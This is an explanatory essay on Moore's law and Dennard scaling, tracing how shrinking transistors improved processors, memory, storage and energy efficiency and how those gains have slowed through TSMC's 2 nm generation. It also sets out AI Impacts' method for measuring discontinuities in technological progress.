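# Moore's law as a shared driver of smooth progress across computing

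## Moore's law and how a jump in progress is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is a microscopic electronic switch, usually made of silicon, a material that conducts electricity only under some conditions. A small signal at one terminal turns a much larger current on or off. *Transistors*, an introductory page by the Belgian chip research centre imec, compares this to a valve, where light pressure releases a strong flow. "On" can stand for 1 and "off" for 0, and engineers combine transistors into logic gates, small circuits that perform basic operations on those digits. A chip, or integrated circuit, is one piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wires between them.

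Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,312 transistors, according to *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004). In June 2026 IBM presented a research chip with nearly 100 billion transistors in an area the size of a fingernail, as reported in *IBM introduces 'first sub-1 nanometre chip' technology* (Combs, 2026). Processors, memory chips and the electronics that send and receive data over cables all use transistors, so smaller and cheaper transistors could improve many kinds of equipment at the same time. A shared driver is an input like this, whose improvement raises several measures of performance together. For about half a century most measures of computing rose exponentially and, on the usual account, without sudden leaps.

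### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in the trade magazine *Electronics*. Moore (1965) argued that there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also lowers the share of chips that work. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was 50. Moore wrote that it had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year" and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. Moore based the forecast on a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*.

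Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the 65,000-fold gain in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these gave a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that used less of the surface for wiring and for isolation between components. Moore expected at most another factor of four from this source, so growth had to slow, to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches the past gains from area and finer lines alone, since a 640-fold gain in sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

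The two-year version lasted. The often-quoted 18-month version comes from David House, an Intel executive who was forecasting chip performance rather than transistor counts. Carver Mead of Caltech gave the law its name, and the Computer History Museum describes the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers took it as a schedule to meet. Mollick (2006) finds the law's reputation as a "stable ruler" for companies hard to reconcile with its record, noting first that Moore halved the rate after only ten years.

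### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal span of time. If N₀ is the starting amount and T the doubling time in years, the amount after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the bottom for most of its length and then shoots up, so most of the history is invisible. A logarithmic chart gives the same height to every equal multiplication: the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula shows what becomes of the curve:

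log N(t) = log N₀ + (log 2 / T) × t

This is the equation of a straight line, and its slope depends only on the doubling time. A steeper line means faster doubling, and a bend means the growth rate changed. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) plots transistor counts from 1970 onwards this way, and the result is close to a straight line for more than fifty years.

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. If it doubles every two years, the yearly factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, so it grows 41% a year. The rate is less than 50% because each year's growth builds on the last. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every log 2 / log g years, so the 50% a year that Patterson gives for processor bandwidth means it doubles about every 1.7 years.

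| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10-fold |

Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. Moore's 1975 revision cut the expected gain per decade from a thousandfold to 32-fold. From the 4004 to IBM's 2026 chip, the transistor count rose by a factor of about 43 million, or a little over 25 doublings in 55 years, which is roughly one every 2.2 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the trend, because the 4004 was a product while IBM's chip is a laboratory device, and because IBM's count is for an area the size of a fingernail, much larger than the 4004's 11 square millimetres.

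### Four families of measures

Transistor counts do not in themselves matter to people who use computers, as Our World in Data points out. Users care about speed, capacity and cost, which have to be measured separately. Processing speed is measured in instructions or arithmetic operations per second. Memory holds the data a processor is currently working on, mostly in DRAM chips, and engineers track both how much a chip holds and how fast data can be read from it. Storage keeps data after the power goes off, on magnetic disks or flash chips, and is commonly measured in bits per unit of volume. Communication moves data between machines over a cable or a network, and is measured in bits per second.

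Each of these four families has a raw measure, which is the best performance anyone has reached at any cost, and a price-performance measure, which is how much computing, memory, storage or bandwidth a dollar buys. Raw performance can improve without price-performance, because a government can set a speed record by buying a bigger machine with no gain in calculations per dollar. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses both measures for storage, bandwidth and computation, in inflation-adjusted dollars. Its storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks but does not include memory chips, which is one reason to follow memory separately, as Patterson does. Patterson also separates bandwidth, the amount of data that moves per second, from latency, the time a single request takes.

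Series of this kind usually include only record performances. Nagy and colleagues exclude every machine that an earlier one had matched or beaten, so their lines show the best performance to date.

### Counting a jump in years

A 50% gain in a year is ordinary for a processor but would be astonishing for the span of a bridge, so a percentage alone is a poor test of suddenness. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures suddenness in years instead. It takes the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the new gain and subtracts the years that actually passed. The result is the size of the jump, which it calls the discontinuity. A jump of ten to a hundred years is moderate, and one of a hundred years or more is large.

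Their own example is simple. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and now a new device reaches 800. The gain is 200 units. At 2 units a year it would have taken 100 years, and it took five, so the jump is 95 years. For any trend that rises by a fixed amount each year:

jump = (new value − last value) / yearly gain − years elapsed

Because of the final subtraction, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts no jump when a field stands still for a century and then makes up in a single day all the progress that the trend implied.

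For an exponential trend, the years of progress are the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time:

jump = T × log₂(new value / last value) − years elapsed

Suppose that transistor counts double every two years under Moore's law, and that a new chip appears two years after the last record. To make a ten-year jump, the chip must contain twelve years' worth of progress. That is six doublings, so it needs 64 times as many transistors as its predecessor, where the trend would give it twice as many. A hundred-year jump would take 51 doublings, a factor of more than two million billion, which no plausible chip could achieve. In a technology that doubles every twenty years, a device 32 times ahead of trend has made a hundred-year jump, while the same lead under Moore's law is a jump of only ten years. The lack of hundred-year jumps in computing is therefore weak evidence of gradual progress,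 and the ten-year threshold is the more useful one to watch.

Headline writers use "jump" more loosely. Greene (2026), in *'This is the next jump in technology'*, reports that IBM's chip delivers 50% better performance than the current generation. That is a little over one year of progress for a measure that grows by 41% a year.

The size of a jump also depends on the past trend it is measured against, and choosing that trend takes judgement. The AI Impacts researchers decide case by case whether a series looks linear or exponential, lean towards exponential when in doubt, and average the rate over the stretch of history that seems relevant. The choice can matter a good deal. If the measure in the example had been growing exponentially, at 2 units in 600 (a third of a percent) a year, the jump would shrink from 95 years to about 81. For warship size, AI Impacts finds several jumps against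 linear or exponential trends but none against a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential. To avoid weak cases, the researchers require at least two earlier data points, and they call a jump "robust" only if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A trend's growth rate can change permanently without a jump in its level. On a logarithmic chart, a jump is a vertical step, after which the line may continue at its old slope, while a change in growth rate is a bend. Moore's 1975 revision was a change in growth rate, which Moore described as a change in "slope". No single product fell far short of the trend, but the gap grew wide over time. At the old rate, a chip in 1985 would have had about 67 million components, and Moore now expected several million. Some events cause both a jump and a change in growth rate. After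 the printing press, the output of books in Western Europe jumped, and its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43, as estimated by AI Impacts.

To distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting speed-up, the AI Impacts researchers keep the old trend after one surprising advance. If a second follows directly, they start a new, steeper trend from the next point. A lasting speed-up can therefore count as one or two jumps before it becomes part of the trend.

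Over a long period, bends in a trend are easy to see but hard to date. Nagy and colleagues found that a constant doubling time could not describe any of their six series, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century, because doubling times shortened over the decades. A continuously steepening curve fitted the series about as well as two straight lines with a kink between them, so the data do not show whether progress in information technology sped up gradually or at a particular moment.

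### Smooth trends across changing technologies

The technology behind these series changed completely. Calculation moved from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits, and long-distance cables went from copper to optical fibre. A new technology often speeds up progress. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives the laser as an example. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, and every six months for more than fifteen years after 1960. Korzekwa, then a researcher at AI Impacts, names computer hardware as an obvious exception, with trends that "remain remarkably smooth across major changes in underlying technology".

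Korzekwa makes the remark in passing, without measurements, and puts the chance that at least one of the post's general claims is mostly wrong at about 50%. The remark also fits somewhat poorly with the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found. The two agree if "smooth" means only that the lines have no vertical steps. But Korzekwa offers computing as an exception to a claim about growth rates, which suggests the stronger reading, that new technologies did not even bend the lines much. That is doubtful over a whole century. Even the weaker reading needs an explanation, because there is no obvious reason for a new technology with different physics to start roughly where the old one left off.

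People who study AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, care about that explanation because a large jump then could shift power abruptly and take most people by surprise. AI Impacts gives this concern as a reason for its whole investigation. If AI progress turns out to be as smooth as progress in the hardware it runs on, present trends should give some warning of what is coming.

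## How smaller transistors improved speed, capacity, power and cost together

A transistor that is smaller in every direction takes up less room on the chip, switches faster and uses less energy each time it switches. It usually costs less too, because a factory processes a whole disc of silicon, called a wafer, at once, and a wafer holds more small transistors than large ones. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule now called Dennard scaling, which says that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together makes it faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant.

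### Dennard's rules, step by step

In the kind of transistor that Dennard studied, an electrode called the gate sits above a strip of silicon, the channel, with a thin insulating layer between them. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the channel. The gate, insulator and channel form a capacitor, which stores electric charge. One transistor switches the next by charging or discharging the next one's capacitor, so speed and energy use both depend on how much charge has to move.

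If engineers divide every length in a transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and also divide the voltage by k, the electric field inside the transistor does not change. This is because the field is voltage divided by distance. The transistor therefore keeps working as before.

1. Each transistor is k times shorter and k times narrower, so k² times as many fit into the same area.
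2. Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
3. The charge that has to move is capacitance times voltage, which falls by k². The current falls only by k. The switching delay is charge divided by current, so it falls by k, and the clock, the regular beat that paces a chip's circuits, can run k times faster.
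4. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by k³.
5. Power is energy per second. Each switch takes k³ times less energy but the transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls by k².

With k² times as many transistors, each drawing k² times less power, the power per unit of area stays where it was. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) writes the whole calculation as one product:

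power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = k² × (1/k) × k × (1/k²) = 1

The scaling factor k was usually about 1.4, because chip makers aimed to make the features of each process generation 0.7 times the size of the last. Density then rises by a factor of 1.4², or 1.96, which is roughly the doubling in Moore's law, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. A square millimetre of silicon can therefore do 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as many calculations per second while giving off no more heat. The same shrink fits k² times as many DRAM cells into the same area, since each cell is one transistor and one capacitor.

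Real chips followed this recipe only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, recounts that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four process generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so that new chips would work in existing systems. The industry could tolerate this because it was moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly when it switches, which cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. The voltage then fell in step with transistor size, to about 1.3 volts in the 130-nanometre generation. Power density still rose 30-fold, largely because designers roughly doubled the clock rate in each generation by splitting the work into shorter steps, when faster transistors alone would have raised it 1.4 times. Some of the speed gained in those years therefore came from running chips hotter, which could not continue for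 long.

### Cost per transistor

Dennard's rules do not cover money. For that, one more formula is needed:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / working transistors per wafer

The number of working transistors on a wafer is the total number multiplied by the yield, the share of chips that work. Shrinking transistors raises the total. But a finer process also needs more steps and more expensive machines, so the wafer costs more. The cost per working transistor falls only if the number of working transistors grows faster than the cost of the wafer.

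If a new process raises the wafer cost by 20% and doubles density, the cost per transistor falls to 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 of what it was, a cut of 40%. If the wafer cost rises by 60% and density increases only 1.5 times, each transistor costs about 7% more (1.6 / 1.5 = 1.07). If yield falls from 90% to 70% while engineers are still learning the new process, the 40% saving in the first case shrinks to about 23%.

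For decades, transistor counts rose at little extra cost. The National Research Council describes chips that doubled in complexity each generation "while consuming the same power and not increasing in cost". Moore's law holds only in part if transistor counts keep rising but a buyer who wants twice the transistors pays more than twice the price. Any gain in price-performance then has to come from faster or more energy-efficient transistors, or from better designs.

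### What shrinking does not improve

Wires don't get faster when they shrink. The delay of a wire is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. If a wire becomes k times smaller in all three dimensions, its cross-section shrinks by a factor of k² and its length by a factor of k, so its resistance rises by a factor of k. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so the delay stays the same. The transistors at either end become k times faster, so the wire takes up a larger share of the total time. A wire that crosses the whole chip gets slower, because its length stays the same while it gets thinner. Its resistance rises by a factor of k², and its delay about doubles in each generation. Designers reduce the problem with amplifiers along the wire and thicker wires in the upper layers of the chip, but these use power and space.

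The OpenPOWER Foundation's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, reproduce estimates from a 1998 textbook by Dally and Poulton. By these estimates, the delay of a wire as long as a transistor stayed constant from year to year, while the delay of a wire across the chip grew by 71% a year relative to the delay of a logic gate.

Connections off the chip are a second bottleneck. A pin is a metal contact that links the chip's package to a circuit board. Its size depends on soldering and mechanical strength, so smaller transistors do not make it smaller. Intel's 80286 processor of 1982 had 134,000 transistors and 68 pins, according to the same slides, and the Pentium 4 of 2001 had 42 million transistors and 423 pins. The number of transistors per pin therefore rose from about 2,000 to about 100,000. A chip with that many transistors per pin can calculate much faster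 than it can fetch data.

Memory access time improves slowly for a similar reason. DRAM cells sit in a grid, and to read one, the chip sends a signal along a row wire and then senses a tiny charge on a column wire. These long wires account for most of the access time. As capacity grows, designers use much of the gain to build larger grids, so the wires do not get much shorter relative to the cells. Between 1980 and 2000, the capacity of a DRAM chip rose about 4,000-fold, while access time fell only about fourfold.

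### Why Dennard scaling ended

The scaling rules require the voltage to fall with every generation, but it stopped falling around 2005. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through, and it falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs a gate voltage change of at least 60 millivolts to change this leakage current tenfold, and good devices come close to that limit. In the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), IBM researchers report about 70 millivolts for an experimental design.

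Lowering the threshold voltage by 70 millivolts lets about ten times as much current leak through every transistor that should be off, and lowering it by 140 millivolts raises the leakage a hundredfold. The threshold therefore has a practical floor, as Dennard pointed out in 1974. Once the threshold reaches that floor, lowering the supply voltage further slows the transistor, because its speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold.

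Horowitz and colleagues treat this as a trade-off rather than a single hard limit. Lowering the threshold voltage lets a designer lower the supply voltage without losing speed, which saves energy on every switch but increases the constant leakage. They calculate that the best balance comes when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Designers of new chips therefore allowed leakage on that scale intentionally, and this left little to gain from further cuts in voltage. From the 130-nanometre generation on, the supply voltage fell slowly "if at all".

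The effect on heat follows from the power formula. With the voltage fixed, its term no longer shrinks, so power grows by a factor of k² × (1/k) × k = k² if the clock keeps speeding up, or k² × (1/k) = k if designers freeze the clock. The table gives the change per generation for k = 1.4.

| | Density | Clock rate | Calculations per area | Power per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | 2.0× | 1.4× | 2.7× | 1× |
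| Fixed voltage, rising clock | 2.0× | 1.4× | 2.7× | 2.0× |
| Fixed voltage, frozen clock | 2.0× | 1× | 2.0× | 1.4× |

After three generations, a chip with a rising clock rate would give off 7.5 times as much heat per square millimetre, and one with a fixed clock rate 2.7 times as much. Actual designs fell between the two. In a typical mid-2000s shrink described in the OpenPOWER Foundation slides, voltage fell by only 5% and the clock rate rose by 20%, which multiplied performance by 2.4 and power by 1.5. Horowitz and colleagues called power "the number one problem in modern chip design". After 2015, clock rates grew by only about 3% a year.

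One answer was to put many cores, or complete processing units, on a chip. A core that runs more slowly can run at a lower voltage, so it uses less energy per operation. Suppose a core running at half speed needs only 70% of the voltage. Each operation then takes about half the energy (0.7² ≈ 0.49), so two slow cores do the work of one fast core for about half the power. This takes twice the silicon, which transistor scaling was still supplying cheaply. It also requires splitting a program's work into parallel parts, which is not possible for many programs.

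Specialised chips save energy in another way. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and interpret instructions, and a circuit built for one kind of task can skip most of that work. Graphics processors and AI chips, which repeat the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, combine both approaches.

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. This is true of chips that run all their transistors at full speed, but counts kept rising for twenty years after the voltage stopped falling, so Dennard scaling cannot be strictly necessary for Moore's law. Designers used the extra transistors in ways that generate less heat, such as slower cores, on-chip memory, and specialized circuits that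 stay off most of the time, but the automatic gain in speed ended around 2005.

### Logic density in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, the largest company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its recent process generations are called 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, or N5, N3 and N2. These names once described a physical dimension but are now only labels. N2 was due to enter production in the second half of 2025. TSMC reports that N2 offers 15% more speed or 30% less power than N3, with more than 1.15 times the chip density.

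N2 offers designers extra speed or lower power, whereas Dennard's rules gave them both at once. If a designer takes the extra speed, N2 does about 1.3 times as many calculations per area as its predecessor and gives off about 15% more heat. If the designer takes the lower power, it does 1.15 times as many and gives off about 20% less heat. A classic generation did 2.7 times as many with no extra heat. New processes also now arrive every 24 to 36 months, up from every 18 to 24, according to LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.

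The slowdown is just as clear over a longer period. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports figures from the chip designer MediaTek showing that the area of logic circuits fell by 40% between N5 and N2. That is about 1.7 times the density over two generations, where the old pace would have given four times. TSMC had advertised about the same gain, 1.6 to 1.7 times, for 3 nm logic alone. The discrepancy is probably because MediaTek measured particular circuits and TSMC quoted a favourable case.

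N2 also needed a new kind of transistor. Its channel is a stack of thin sheets completely surrounded by the gate, whereas the previous design had an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The new shape gives the gate better control over the current, which reduces leakage. LaPedus notes that these transistors are harder and more expensive to make. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost "have slowed to a crawl".

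### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip, which usually stores each bit in six transistors. The SRAM cell measures 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's N5 process and 0.0199 in the first version of N3, about 5% smaller (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's 3nm Node*). The improved version, N3E, went back to exactly the N5 size (WikiChip, *IEDM 2022*, 2022), and TSMC's *Memory* page lists 0.021 again for N2. The cell has barely shrunk partly because smaller transistors vary more from one to the next, and a memory cell works reliably only if its transistors are well balanced.

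N2 holds about 10% more SRAM per square millimetre than the generation before. The gain comes from the layout around the cells, where TSMC's engineers doubled the number of cells on each column wire from 256 to 512 so that the supporting circuits take up less room. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, shows how to separate the effect of layout from that of cell size. In TSMC's 7 nm process, a square millimetre held 25 million bits at 0.027 square micrometres each, so the cells filled 67.5% of the area. The same calculation for N2, with 38.1 million bits at 0.021 square micrometres each, gives 80%. Cells of this size would limit density to about 48 million bits per square millimetre even with no supporting circuits, so improvements to the layout will run out soon.

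TSMC's own figure of 0.021 square micrometres is a better guide to the size of an N2 SRAM cell than the 0.0175 listed in Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, which treats the smaller cell as a breakthrough. A later TSMC design, described in a paper at the VLSI Symposium (2026), reaches 37.4 million bits per square millimetre, slightly less than the earlier design.

MediaTek's figures cover a larger, faster type of cell. The six-transistor version shrank by only 2% between N5 and N2, and an eight-transistor version by 18%. If a chip is half logic and half six-transistor memory, shrinking the logic by 40% and the memory by 2% makes the whole chip 21% smaller, about half the reduction in the logic alone. To get around part of the problem, MediaTek's engineers built a ten-transistor cell that fits the layout rules for ordinary logic. Although it has more transistors, it stores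 22% to 63% more bits per area than the standard eight-transistor cell.

### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, and reports conflict. One widely repeated figure for N2 is $30,000. Jones, of the chip analysis firm TechInsights, puts the price of a 3 nm wafer below $20,000, so N2 would cost over 50% more for 1.15 times the density. Jones doubts that customers would accept this and expects a lower price for N2. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a supply-chain report that 3 nm wafers sell for $25,000 to $27,000, which would make the price increase for N2 much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* repeats a rumour from the Taiwanese press about A16, the generation after N2, which is expected to increase density by only 1.07 to 1.10 times.

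| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm to N2, Jones's 3 nm price and the rumoured N2 price | up more than 50% | 1.15× | up 30% or more |
| 3 nm to N2, supply-chain report in TrendForce | up 11% to 20% | 1.15× | down 3% to up 4% |
| N2 to A16, rumoured prices | up 50% | 1.07× to 1.10× | up 36% to 40% |

None of these comes close to the 40% cut in the first worked case above. Even the most favourable leaves the price of a transistor roughly flat. However, prices can differ from manufacturing costs. TrendForce (2025) linked TSMC's early price talks to a shortage of AI and other high-performance chips, and reported expected rises of 3% to 10% for advanced processes in 2026. Part of what customers pay may therefore reflect scarcity and could fall when supply catches up.

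Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reports that TSMC had received four times as many finished designs for 2 nm as for 3 nm at the same stage. By August 2026, TSMC's monthly capacity for 2 nm chips was heading for 100,000 wafers, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). This demand is only weak evidence that transistors are still getting cheaper, because 30% less power may be worth a higher price per transistor in a data centre that cannot get more electricity or a phone with a small battery.

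### Stacking and packaging

Transistors now shrink slowly, so engineers have started to stack chips. In 2022 AMD bonded a memory chip on top of a processor to add cache, the processor's fast on-chip memory, without taking space from the logic. DRAM makers also stack memory for AI chips. Ahmad and colleagues describe Samsung's HBM4, which stacks twelve DRAM chips on a logic chip and moves 3.3 terabytes per second through 2,048 data pins. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package, and the fine wiring between them eases the pin bottleneck by allowing far more connections than a circuit board would.

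Researchers are also stacking the transistors themselves. CMOS circuits need two complementary types of transistor, which normally sit side by side. An experimental IBM device described in the VLSI Symposium tip sheet places one on top of the other, which could in principle save nearly half the area of each pair.

Stacking transistors makes heat a problem again. Two active layers give off heat through the same surface, so power per area doubles unless each layer uses less. When engineers bond finished chips together, each layer also needs its own processed wafer, so doubling the transistors in a package roughly doubles the cost of silicon, before the cost of bonding. Stacking can therefore keep transistor counts and bandwidth rising, but without the fall in cost per transistor that came with shrinking.

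Memory and packaging now limit AI chips, along with the processor. TrendForce's *MediaTek CEO Flags Memory as One of XPU Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, named computing, memory, the links between chips and advanced packaging as the four growing challenges. Memory makes up about half the cost of an AI chip.

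## How the gains reached processors, memory, disks and communication links

Processors gained the most from smaller transistors because they consist almost entirely of transistors. Memory chips gained much more in capacity than in speed. Disks and optical fibres improved mainly through advances in magnetic and optical technology, although they also needed faster chips to read their signals.

### Processors

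*Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), the standard textbook on computer design, compares processors by how fast they run a fixed set of ordinary programs. The fastest processor of the early 2020s ran them about 90,000 times as fast as the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1978, though speed grew very unevenly over that period.

| Period | Performance per year | Doubling time | Clock rate per year |
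|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | +25% | 3.1 years | under +15% |
| 1986–2003 | +52% | 1.7 years | almost +40% |
| 2003–2011 | +23% | 3.3 years | flat |
| 2011–2015 | +12% | 6.1 years | flat |
| since 2015 | +9% | 8 years | flat |

Clock speed accounts for much of this pattern. A leading processor ran at 16.7 MHz (million cycles per second) in 1986 and at 3,200 MHz in 2003, and a leading processor in 2022 still ran at that speed. Heat stopped the rise once Dennard scaling ended. Since 2008 Intel's chips have had a burst mode, which runs them faster until they get too warm, but even the burst speed rose only about 2% a year between 2011 and 2022.

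Processor performance grew 52% a year over the 17 years to 2003, and better chip technology supplied only part of that growth. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that technology alone, including better circuits, would have given 35% a year. Over 17 years, 52% compounds to a factor of about 1,200 and 35% to about 160. Better designs, such as simpler instructions, running several instructions at once, and caches, supplied the remaining factor of about 7.5. Technology thus accounts for about seven of the ten doublings and design for about three, though other studies attribute the growth about equally to the two. Both splits understate the contribution of transistors, because caches and parallel circuits need a great many of them.

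After 2003 designers put their extra transistors into more cores. Amdahl's law gives the limit of that approach. If a share s of a program has to run in sequence, then n cores speed it up by

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of a program's work must run serially, 16 cores make it only 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. The later growth rates in the table may also overstate single-core gains, because since 2007 the best scores have come from software that automatically spreads the test programs over several cores.

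Improvement in price-performance slowed too. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched the benchmark scores of mostly high-end processors to their prices and fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. Their rates, converted from base-10 logarithms to percentages, show the cost of a calculation falling by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022.

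The last figure is fragile because it averages four benchmarks with conflicting results. Cost per unit of throughput fell by 9% to 11% a year after 2015, but on one test of how fast a chip finishes a single task, cost rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for this kind of arithmetic, partly from AI, may have pushed prices up. Graphics processors did better, with cost per calculation falling by about 28% a year until 2015 and 17% a year afterwards.

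### Energy per calculation

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that computers' calculations per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. In *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues attribute the similar rates of growth in speed and efficiency mainly to smaller transistors.

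Shrinking transistors on a chip cannot be the whole explanation, because computing efficiency was rising before the chip existed. Koomey, in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, notes that efficiency rose even faster in the era of vacuum tubes and during the switch from tubes to transistors. It then rose more slowly while computers used separate transistors.

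Growth in efficiency at full load slowed around 2000. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reported in Electronic Design in 2016 that efficiency had since doubled only about every 2.6 years. They calculated that this cut the gain per decade from 100-fold to 16-fold.

Under Dennard's rules, if a new process generation arrives every two years and divides all lengths and the voltage by 1.4, the energy of one switch falls 2.7-fold, so efficiency doubles roughly every 1.4 years. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy falls only 1.4-fold and efficiency doubles roughly every four years. The observed doubling time of 2.6 years lies between the two, so small further cuts in voltage and more efficient designs must have made up part of the loss.

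Koomey and Naffziger also found a way around the slowdown for ordinary users. A typical computer runs at its peak only 1% to 2% of the time, so most of the savings are in the idle hours. By switching off idle parts of the chip, AMD doubled the efficiency of its laptop chips in typical use every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. These savings are limited because idle power cannot fall below zero, and they don't help a machine that runs close to its peak all day.

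### Memory chips

A DRAM cell is just one transistor and one capacitor, so smaller transistors translated almost directly into more capacity. From the 16-kilobit chip of 1977 to the 64-megabit chip of 1996, capacity quadrupled about every three years, a growth rate of 59% a year.

Since then the pace has dropped in steps. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a short survey from the AI safety institute MIRI, quotes an earlier edition of the Hennessy and Patterson textbook as saying that capacity doubled every two years from 1998, and then only once between 2006 and 2010. According to the current edition, an 8-gigabit chip was on sale in 2014, a 16-gigabit chip in 2019 and a 24-gigabit chip, the first whose capacity was not a power of two, in 2023. The fourfold increase from 8 to 32 gigabits therefore takes at least ten years, which is growth of at most 15% a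 year.

The capacitor is a large part of the reason. It cannot shrink in proportion to the transistor because it has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect. Manufacturers kept its surface large by building it upwards as a tall, thin cylinder, but each generation has to be narrower, which makes the cylinders harder to etch and more likely to lean into each other.

Better transistors account for only part of the growth in memory bandwidth, from 13 megabytes a second for a module of 1980 to 51,000 for one of 2021. Faster circuits at the edge of the chip helped, but so did two changes in organisation. The modules' data paths became four times as wide, and the chips began to read a whole row of cells at once and send it out in a rapid burst, with two transfers per clock cycle. None of this shortens the wait for the first bit, which fell only from 225 to 46 nanoseconds.

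Memory prices fell as capacity grew, and MIRI shows that this fall also slowed. Between 2022 and 2025, the cost per gigabyte of DDR4, a common kind of DRAM, still fell by almost half, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Prices then surged in 2026.

### Disks and flash

A hard disk stores bits as magnetised patches on a spinning platter, and a small head reads and writes them. Its density is the number of tracks per inch multiplied by the number of bits per inch of track. Patterson compares a 1983 drive, which had 800 tracks per inch and 9,550 bits per inch, with a 2003 drive, which had 64,000 and 533,000. Density therefore rose about 4,500-fold over the twenty years, or 52% a year, the same rate at which processor performance grew in its best period.

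Very little of the improvement in disks came from transistors. Much of it came from better heads. In the early 1990s IBM introduced heads that sense a magnetic field through a change in electrical resistance, and in 1997 it introduced a far more sensitive version based on an effect called giant magnetoresistance. Makers also developed platter coatings with finer magnetic grains. Chips helped by decoding the data. As bits get smaller, their signals blur into each other, and a processor in the drive reconstructs the data with error-correcting codes that a cheaper, slower chip could not have run in time. Disks also benefited indirectly from the chip industry, because factories make the heads with similar methods of printing fine patterns.

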